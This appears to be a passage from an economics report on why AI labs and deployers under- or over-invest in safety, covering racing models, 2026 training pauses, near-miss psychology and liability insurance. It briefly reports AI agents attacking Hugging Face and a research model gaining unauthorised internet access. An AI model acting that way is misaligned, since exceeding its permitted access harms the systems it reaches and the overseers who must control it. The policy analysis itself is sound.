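- The labs compete for a prize, such as market leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much speed matters. The prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to gain.

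Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months spent with models that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). V is the amount by which H falls if all the labs take one month longer.

A lab that delays alone lowers H by only V/N. It gives up r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in expected winnings, so it slows down only if V/N is at least the sum of the two. Multiplying by N gives

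V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In equilibrium, the two sides are equal. A rule that slowed every lab equally would not change their odds of winning, so tightening it would be worthwhile as long as V ≥ r. Competition therefore makes a catastrophe more likely if V rises as labs do more capability research. If nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, V would be negative and slowing down would only add risk.

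Gan's main example has three labs and sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay only if V is at least 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% that would be needed under a common rule.

| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
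| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed did not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three racing labs would spend 50%, so these figures are not forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

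All these cases hold safety research at 5% of computing power. If every lab in the model had to spend 25% on it, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would offset some of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into capability. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would leave a 4% chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed and the risk of disaster rises. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm that dropped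 out just as hard, so it may as well try to win.

In an earlier model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that a catastrophe is most likely with two rival developers. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least careful one determines the chance of a catastrophe. If the prize is worth a tenth of each developer's loss from a catastrophe, and a 1% stronger technology raises a developer's odds of winning by 3%, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 4.5% with five. If the same 1% edge raises the odds by 35%, the chance is 42% with two developers and 32% with five.

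The models differ on what an extra rival changes. In Polborn's model, a developer that takes the most risk bears the full loss regardless of how many rivals it has, and a small advantage is less likely to win when there are more rivals. In Gan's main version, each extra lab reduces the share of the total hazard that any one lab controls. When Gan instead holds the hazard per lab fixed, a fourth lab slightly weakens each lab's reason to race, but the total risk still rises because there are more labs. Polborn also finds that a single developer would be safer than two.

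Rivals can also restrain each other without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Going faster than safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Disasters occur at rate λ, assumed here to be constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research.

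| Danger | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger favours restraint because the firms stand to lose their own profits. Tan (2025) similarly concludes in *The Suicide Region* that a race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms keep new models secret for a while, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. People may also take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development.

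### The pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes slowed down in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When the company announced this in August, its largest planned training runs were still on hold, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued. The halt therefore delayed OpenAI's research but probably lost it few immediate sales.

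Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume. OpenAI also tightened network restrictions. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, so the pause held back capability research more than safety research.

OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that this training now runs without live internet access.

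Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Under Gan's assumptions, if one of three racing labs finished six weeks later, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by about one percentage point. A delay of two or three days would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Even a lab that permanently adopted the common rule's speed on its own would achieve only 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Its two rivals would slow down somewhat, from 50% of computing to 35%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to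 slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment, but in Gan's model a small step can make them speed up if the prize is modest.

A voluntary pause is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer spends enough on oversight. Both of OpenAI's halts followed failures of its controls, and the second began about a month after it announced new protections following the first. The halts are better evidence that its earlier oversight fell short than that its new oversight is sufficient. Anthropic's delay can't be explained by a failure of its controls, but the length of the delay doesn't show how much risk another dollar of oversight would remove. A developer may also stop reducing risk at the point that suits its own interests, while much of the risk to outsiders remains.

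### When competition rewards care

Competition can push deployers in the other direction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models deployers that rent the same AI model and sell competing products. Each can collect data to train the model to make fewer harmful mistakes, such as bad legal advice. Mistakes cost a deployer money through fines or a damaged reputation, so a deployer that makes fewer has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals.

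Competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because each gains partly by taking sales from the others, which adds nothing to the industry's profit. Suppose there are five deployers, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of mistakes. If their products score 0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity, where 1 means identical, each ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit, rising to 91% more at 0.8. If we also count consumers' gains from cheaper products, but not the harm that mistakes do them, deployers invest about 3% too little at 0.5 and 9% too much at 0.8.

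The developer may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

In Gan's race, labs win business from one another by being faster, whereas Tsoy's deployers win it by having fewer costly accidents. This difference depends on Tsoy's assumption that deployers pay for their mistakes. When customers bear the loss instead, a careless firm suffers only if customers can recognise its carelessness and go elsewhere.

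### Customers who cannot see oversight

Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada working paper, study firms that look after their clients' money or data. Events happen in this order:

1. An attacker chooses what share ℓ of the losses will fall on clients rather than on the firm. Stealing clients' savings hurts mainly the clients, while locking a firm's computers for ransom hurts mainly the firm.
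2. Firms choose their fees and how much to spend on security. Clients see the fees but not the security.
3. Clients choose a firm.
4. The attacker decides how much effort to put in. The attack succeeds with a probability equal to that effort divided by the sum of effort and security.

For simplicity, suppose that security costs $1 a unit and the attacker can keep everything it steals. A firm that looks after an amount Y then spends (1 − ℓ)²Y/4 on security, and the attack succeeds with probability (1 + ℓ)/2. The attacker wants as little security as possible, so it puts the whole loss on clients (ℓ = 1). Firms then spend nothing, and every attack succeeds. Clients would pay for protection, but a firm could take the extra fee and not buy any. Clients expect this, so they choose the cheapest firm.

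If clients could see security, firms would compete on it and spend Y/4, regardless of who bore the loss. Ahnert and colleagues also consider firms that can buy an independent rating. If a rating costs j dollars per dollar of security, the attacker sets ℓ at √(j/(1 + j)). The table applies this to a firm that looks after $10m.

| What firms can show clients | Share of loss on clients | Security spending | Chance that the attack succeeds | Security plus expected loss |
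|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $0 | 100% | $10m |
| A rating that costs $1 per dollar of security | 71% | $0.21m | 85% | $8.75m |
| A rating that costs 10 cents | 30% | $1.22m | 65% | $7.73m |
| Their actual security | Any | $2.5m | 50% | $7.5m |

No firm buys a rating in this equilibrium. If the attacker harmed only clients, firms would buy ratings to attract them and would have to invest in security to earn a good one. The attacker avoids this by shifting just enough of the loss onto firms so that they protect themselves without buying a rating. The availability of a cheap rating therefore removes about 90% of the avoidable cost even though nobody buys it, but firms still spend only half as much on security as they would if clients could see it. In the model, a legal minimum for security could remove the rest of the avoidable cost.

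The result that firms spend nothing depends on an attacker choosing the victims. An AI agent's own mistakes are not aimed at whoever has the least protection, so a deployer that bears part of the loss still has a reason to prevent them. Suppose customers bear $20m of the $40m that an incident at the example firm costs outsiders. Spending $675,000 instead of $347,000 on oversight would save these customers $378,000 a year and leave the firm $138,000 worse off. Customers who could see the extra oversight would pay enough in higher fees to cover that $138,000. If they can't see it, the firm has no reason to spend more than $347,000.

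The model also covers a single round of business. In practice, clients hear about some breaches and can leave afterwards, which gives firms a reason to invest even in security that clients cannot see. But Ahnert and colleagues cite research showing that firms under-report cyber attacks, which weakens this incentive.

### Whether buyers reward proof

Buyers can demand evidence before they sign a contract. Large companies often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's security controls. Firms such as BitSight and UpGuard sell security scores that work much like credit ratings. Buyers may not even negotiate with a supplier that can't provide such evidence.

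This demand shows that some buyers care about certification, but not that certification itself wins business. Well-run firms are more likely to seek a certificate and may also have better products, so comparing the sales of certified and uncertified firms would exaggerate the certificate's effect. A fairer test would follow similar suppliers before and after a large buyer began to require certification.

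A certificate may also leave out what a buyer of AI agents most needs to know, because an auditor can confirm that a firm has a monitor without measuring how many harmful actions it misses. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the audit results. Customers may therefore not learn what the audits found.

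Oversight can also recover some of its cost by making an agent more useful, which customers notice without an audit. Firms that switched from human approval to Anthropic's monitor may have become more productive. A customer might let an agent make payments only if the agent has a spending limit and a way to reverse mistakes. If each dollar of oversight brings the example firm 30 cents of extra profit this way and causes no costly delay, k falls to 0.7 and the best spend rises from $347,000 to $435,000. At 50 cents, the best spend is $532,000.

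Whether k is above or below 1 probably depends on who the customers are. A bank that inspects its suppliers can reward careful oversight. A consumer choosing between two shopping agents can compare price and speed, but has little way of knowing how well each company supervises its agent.

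## Why firms may neglect rare catastrophic losses

A firm may spend too little on preventing even those losses it would bear entirely itself, because it can see the sales it loses to faster rivals but never the disasters its oversight prevented. Suppose a firm faces the same 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $5bn loss as the judgment-proof firm with $500m of assets, but would bear the whole loss and could afford to pay it. The oversight spending that best serves its own interests is $607,000.

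A firm's managers might spend less on overseeing AI agents because they underestimate the risk, because they expect to leave before a loss occurs, or because the firm is short of cash and cuts safety first. Better data could correct an underestimate, but it would not persuade a manager who is about to retire to spend more.

### What a clean record proves

If each firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, about 98% of firms will see none in 20 years (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). Nearly every firm that ignores the risk will therefore appear to be right for two decades, and will report slightly higher profits than rivals that guard against it.

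Those 20 years prove very little. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value that 20 clean years cannot exclude is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20),

or about 14%, which is 140 times the true risk. Excluding everything above 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 clean years.

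A sensible manager would therefore lower their estimate of the risk slowly. Suppose they start by thinking the yearly risk of a catastrophic loss is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. After 20 years without such a loss, they should still give the higher figure a 41% chance. Their average estimate of the risk falls from 1.05% to 0.87%, which hardly justifies cutting the oversight budget.

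Firms can learn faster by pooling their records, since 150 firms together accumulate 3,000 years of experience in 20 years. But this works only if their risks are similar and don't change over time.

Experience is more useful when a risk is larger or the firm takes it more often. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Lost in Space*, Pielke (2024) recalls concluding from that history and simple binomial arithmetic that NASA was almost certain to lose another shuttle. Columbia broke up 88 flights after Challenger. If the risk was 2% per flight, for example, the chance of at least one more loss in those 88 flights was 83%.

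### Near-misses read as successes

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, because most of them have never seen one, whereas people who read a stated probability often give such events too much. Managers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger of a rare failure, but those who judge their agents by a record without serious failures are more likely to underestimate it.

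*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that near-misses, in which only chance prevented a disaster, can worsen the neglect of rare catastrophic losses instead of correcting it. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Their ratings after a near-miss were similar to those after a success, and were clearly lower only after a failure.

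In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group learned about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A firm may therefore need to do more than tell its managers the correct probability. The participants had no real budget or career at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that near-misses encourage risk-taking than of how much this costs firms.

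The effect also depends on how people see the near-miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and are more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. If a payment limit stops an agent from sending $2m to a criminal, staff can report that the limit worked or that the agent tried to send the money. Both reports are true, but the second is more likely to lead to better oversight. A later study of NASA, described by Design World, found that staff recognise more near-misses when leaders emphasise safety over goals such as efficiency.

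The Deepwater Horizon disaster followed a near-miss of this kind. In December 2009, a crew from the drilling company Transocean tested a barrier in a North Sea well and declared it sound. The barrier then failed, but the crew shut the well in time. Four months later, a crew on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico misread a similar test on a well owned by BP. The blowout killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A presidential commission reported in 2011 that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons of the earlier incident. OpenAI had a comparable warning in May 2026, when one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face.

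### When the typical incident misleads

A firm with plenty of incidents on record can still misjudge the cost of the next one. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few enormous ones account for much of the total. Economists often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. The table sets m at $100,000.

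| α | Typical (median) loss | Average loss | Incidents above $10m | Their share of total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | $600,000 | 0.40% | 40% |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1m | 0.63% | 63% |
| 1.05 | $193,000 | $2.1m | 0.79% | 79% |

From the top row to the bottom, the typical loss rises by about a fifth, while the average rises sevenfold. A firm with 20 incidents on record could hardly tell which row described its own risk. Even if α were 1.1, there would be an 88% chance that none of those losses exceeded $10m.

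Oversight budgets should depend on the average loss. Suppose a firm would have one incident a year without oversight, and losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1. The firm should spend $232,000 on oversight, but it will spend only $37,000 if it mistakes the typical loss for the average. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the tail, because a Pareto distribution has no upper limit, whereas a firm can't lose more than its assets.

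Cyber losses show a similar gap. In Romanosky's data, the median data breach cost about $170,000 and the average almost $6m. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 put typical direct losses from cyber incidents at around $500,000, but estimated that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5bn.

The losses in the largest recent cases were about that size. In 2024, hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims across the US. The attack cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3bn that year. The hackers got in through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, a cheap and common precaution. In 2025, an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9bn, spread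 over more than 5,000 organisations. These attacks show how much a firm can lose when systems that an agent might be able to reach are disrupted. People carried out both, so neither measures how much an agent's own mistakes could cost.

### Managers who leave before the loss

A manager can understand the risk and still gain by neglecting it. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1m and would reduce expected losses by $200,000 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the firm would gain $1m on average over the ten years. A manager who plans to leave in four years, and whose bonus depends on profit, counts only $800,000 of the savings and rejects the system. Planning to leave soon distorts a manager's spending on reviewers' wages less, because the firm pays the wages and gets the protection in the same year.

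Managers also can't lose as much as their firms. Suppose a manager receives 1% of profits, so that $1m of oversight costs them $10,000. Their share of a $5bn loss would be $50m, but they may have only $5m of pay and future earnings to lose. They would then treat the loss as if it were $500m and spend $124,000 of the firm's money on oversight instead of $607,000. The judgment-proof firm also spends $124,000, but the shareholders of the manager's firm have the full $5bn at stake.

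The cleanest test of whether executives favor the short term concerns investment rather than safety. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) examines periods in which chief executives gained the right to sell some of their shares. Companies usually fix these dates years ahead, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. Research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more shares became available to sell. Executives seem to have cared more about the current share price when they could soon sell.

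In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied workplace safety, which is a closer parallel to oversight. They found higher injury rates at firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This fits the idea that managers sacrifice safety for this year's results. But the pressure to do so could come from shareholders who want quick profits, even if the manager intends to stay for decades.

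Neither study measures rare disasters, which can have serious personal consequences for managers. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, lost his job within months of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The threat of such consequences deters neglect only if the disaster happens while the manager is still at the firm, or if the firm can reclaim the manager's pay afterwards.

### Firms that are short of cash

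A firm that must soon repay a loan may value a dollar today at more than a dollar, because raising more money would be expensive. If it values a dollar at $2, it will spend a dollar on oversight only if that prevents at least $2 of expected loss. The firm with the 1-in-1,000 risk then cuts its oversight budget from $607,000 to $400,000.

The same reasoning applies to any spending, but protection against rare losses is easy to cut. A factory loses output immediately if it postpones repairing a broken machine, but a firm that postpones an audit of its agents will probably notice nothing.

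In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested whether firms short of money have more workplace injuries. They matched government injury records to company accounts for 2,251 US firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher relative to the average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

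Indebted firms might have worse managers, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The last column scales each estimate to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a firm's assets.

| Event | Firms affected | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary US tax cut on profits brought home from abroad, after 2004 | Firms with foreign profits gained cash | −8.7% |
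| The credit crunch of 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | +11.9% |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Oil companies' other businesses had more cash when prices rose | −8.4% |

The credit crunch is the weakest test because injuries at the affected workplaces were already following a different trend. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. Still, all three estimates are in the same direction, and a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that workplace safety worsens when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs.

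Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. This suggests that firms short of cash give up some safety spending that would have paid for itself.

More money does not always make a firm safer, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices went up. When prices are high, a mine loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of production. Injuries fell when price changes brought in cash without making current production more valuable, which supports Cohn and Wardlaw. A firm in an AI boom may resemble a mine when prices are high, in that it can afford oversight but loses more business by slowing down.

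The rate of everyday injuries can also be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused someone to miss a day's work. Cohn and Wardlaw cite some evidence on more serious accidents, including Nancy Rose's 1990 finding that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have them.

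The presidential commission found that many of the decisions that made the Deepwater Horizon blowout more likely also saved time and money. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58m over budget, and pressure on the project's budget might explain BP's choices. The company as a whole was not short of cash, since it had made a profit of more than $16bn the year before and could easily have paid for more tests. The commission also blamed poor risk management and poor communication between the companies, which is at least as consistent with misjudgment as with deliberate saving.

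### Firms that guard against rare losses

Large companies often pay for protection against unlikely disasters. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2015) studied purchases by about 1,800 large US companies and found that when prices rose, they cut back less on terrorism cover than on ordinary property insurance. If their managers ignored small probabilities, they should have cut terrorism cover first.

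This is good evidence that not all firms neglect catastrophes, but weaker evidence about oversight. Buyers vividly remembered the attacks of September 2001, and US law required insurers to offer terrorism cover, so buyers had to consider it. An insurer also estimates the risk and quotes a price. A manager setting an oversight budget gets no quote and has to think of the disaster unprompted. Oversight is also meant to prevent losses, while insurance by itself only pays for them.

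Airlines spend heavily on prevention. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) put the risk of US commercial flying at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near-misses with obvious danger, but not after near-misses that carried no clear warning. Madsen nevertheless said in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016) that airlines give more attention to near-misses than any other industry does.

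Even in aviation, people can fail to act on warnings. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights, and airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

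The airport's 39 months without a collision could not exclude a risk of almost one collision a year. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, were much more informative. If one in 500 such encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 19 years. A firm could use the same method for agents by counting the dangerous actions its monitors stop, then estimating how often one would get through.

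The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had the data but did not analyse it properly or act in time. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), described in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* how past success had made the danger harder to see. Controllers often relied on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and because this had worked so many times, a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. The FAA and the army do not seek profits, so this kind of neglect can arise without commercial pressure.

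Nuclear power also has strong outside checks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* recounts that the US split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, which gave the industry a separate safety regulator. Plant operators share lessons through two industry bodies, INPO in the US and WANO worldwide. This is in their own interest, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

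In both industries, someone outside the firm investigates accidents and spreads the lessons, and accidents are almost impossible to hide. Airlines also make it easier for staff to admit mistakes. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book on airline close calls describes rules that encourage people to report errors in a field where misconduct is a sensitive subject.

AI agents meet some of these conditions. Thousands of firms run the same few models, so a developer could learn from far more cases than any one firm could. Agents' actions leave logs, and monitors can record every dangerous action they block. But developers replace their models often, which quickly makes old data less useful. A firm can also hide an agent's near-miss much more easily than an airline can hide a crash. Services Australia did not hear about an actual break-in for 12 weeks, so outsiders can hardly count on hearing about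 failed attempts.

### How much to spend against the worst case

The worst loss that researchers discuss is human extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much the US should spend each year to make it less likely. The estimate is a social optimum for the whole country, since it counts the lives of everyone alive there.

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk, which strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. They should spend until the last dollar adds as much to their expected future as it would have added to their consumption today. This is the marginal rule again, with remaining life in place of the firm's loss. Jones rearranges it as

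s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V,

where s is the share of income to spend. The other terms are:

- η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- δ, the probability of extinction that remains
- V, the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption

US agencies value a life at about $10m, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP. Jones considers this a cautious figure.

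The full model lets η and δ change as spending rises. In its baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
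| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

As in the Gordon–Loeb model, the best amount to spend is highest when spending is moderately effective. It drops to zero if the risk without spending is only 0.1%, or if either the share of risk that spending can remove or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

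Nobody knows the true values of the risk and the other main inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the other inputs widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

The 8.1% averages the best choices of people who each know the true risk and how well spending works. A government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so the figure is not quite a recommendation. The most important input, how much risk a given sum would remove, is also the least certain, and Jones had no data on it. The model also does not account for whether there are enough capable researchers to use hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

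Jones is confident, though, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310bn a year.

No developer has a financial reason to spend on that scale. At $10m a life, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $100,000 for each American, or about $34tn for the whole country. A developer worth $1tn that considered only its own market value would put its expected loss at $10bn, about 0.03% of the national loss. Jones's estimate covers only extinction, not the smaller catastrophes that would ruin one firm or its customers, and it doesn't divide the total between governments, developers and deployers.

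## Insurance and required minimums

A government that wants firms to oversee their AI agents more closely can require them to insure against harm their agents might do, set minimum standards, require firms to report incidents, or fine them. Each works only if someone outside the firm can tell good oversight from bad.

### When insurance makes a firm more careful

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies people who could cause more harm than they can pay for. The law lets them take part in a risky activity only if their assets and liability insurance together reach a set amount. Insurers compete, so the premium equals the losses they expect to pay.

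How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can see how careful customers are, more care earns them a lower premium. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium. Because the insurer bears the loss, customers then take less care than they would without insurance, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose the example firm is strictly liable and must insure all $40m of outsiders' losses. If the insurer can observe the firm's oversight, the firm minimises

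z + S(z,v)L + S(z,v)E,

where the last term is the premium. This is the same sum that society wants to minimise, so the firm spends $900,000 on oversight and pays a premium of $800,000. If the insurer can't observe oversight, the firm treats the premium as fixed and considers only its own $10m loss. It then spends $347,000, as if it owed outsiders nothing. The insurer expects this and charges about $1.79m.

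Shavell also describes a weaker kind of moral hazard, in which paying the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for insurance has $170,000 at stake. If the example firm can count its own assets towards the requirement, as Shavell's rule allows, this is the only kind of moral hazard that affects it. It would then need about $31m of cover, and an incident would still cost it everything it had left after paying the premium.

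| Required cover | Oversight if the premium reflects it | Oversight if the premium ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $532,000 | $532,000 |
| About $31m, on top of the firm's own assets | $900,000 | $516,000 |
| $40m, all of outsiders' losses | $900,000 | $347,000 |

A regulator that doubts insurers' ability to judge oversight should therefore make firms keep their own money at risk.

Real insurers will see some of a firm's oversight but not all of it. If the premium falls by a share φ of the expected harm to outsiders that oversight prevents, the firm spends

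z* = (√(av(L + φE)) − 1)/a.

When φ is a half, this comes to $675,000. When φ is a quarter, it is $532,000, the same as with no insurance. Full cover therefore makes the example firm more careful only if premiums reflect more than a quarter of the harm its oversight prevents.

The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Under strict liability, running its agents costs it $1.165m a year without insurance and $1.9m with full cover, because the premium includes harm the firm could otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. If the agents earn only $1.5m, the extra cost is useful because it leads the firm to stop running agents that are a net loss to society. But if the insurer can't observe oversight, the total cost rises to about $2.58m, and the firm will give up even agents that earn $2.2m and would be worth running with proper oversight.

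A regulator could instead admit only firms with enough assets to pay for the harm. This doesn't weaken their incentives, but a $50m requirement would shut out the example firm however much its agents earned. Shavell finds that insurance is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care firms take, and that otherwise either can be better.

Insurers can observe little of how carefully people drive. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. Insurance might reduce a firm's care even more, because an insured driver still risks their own life, while a firm risks only money.

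### What insurers cover in late 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent" cover, provided unintentionally by policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Several contributors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures agents, so they have an interest in a larger market.

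Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
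| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, a definition broad enough to cover most AI agents. Verisk based it on existing government definitions, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big “I”, a US association of insurance agents.

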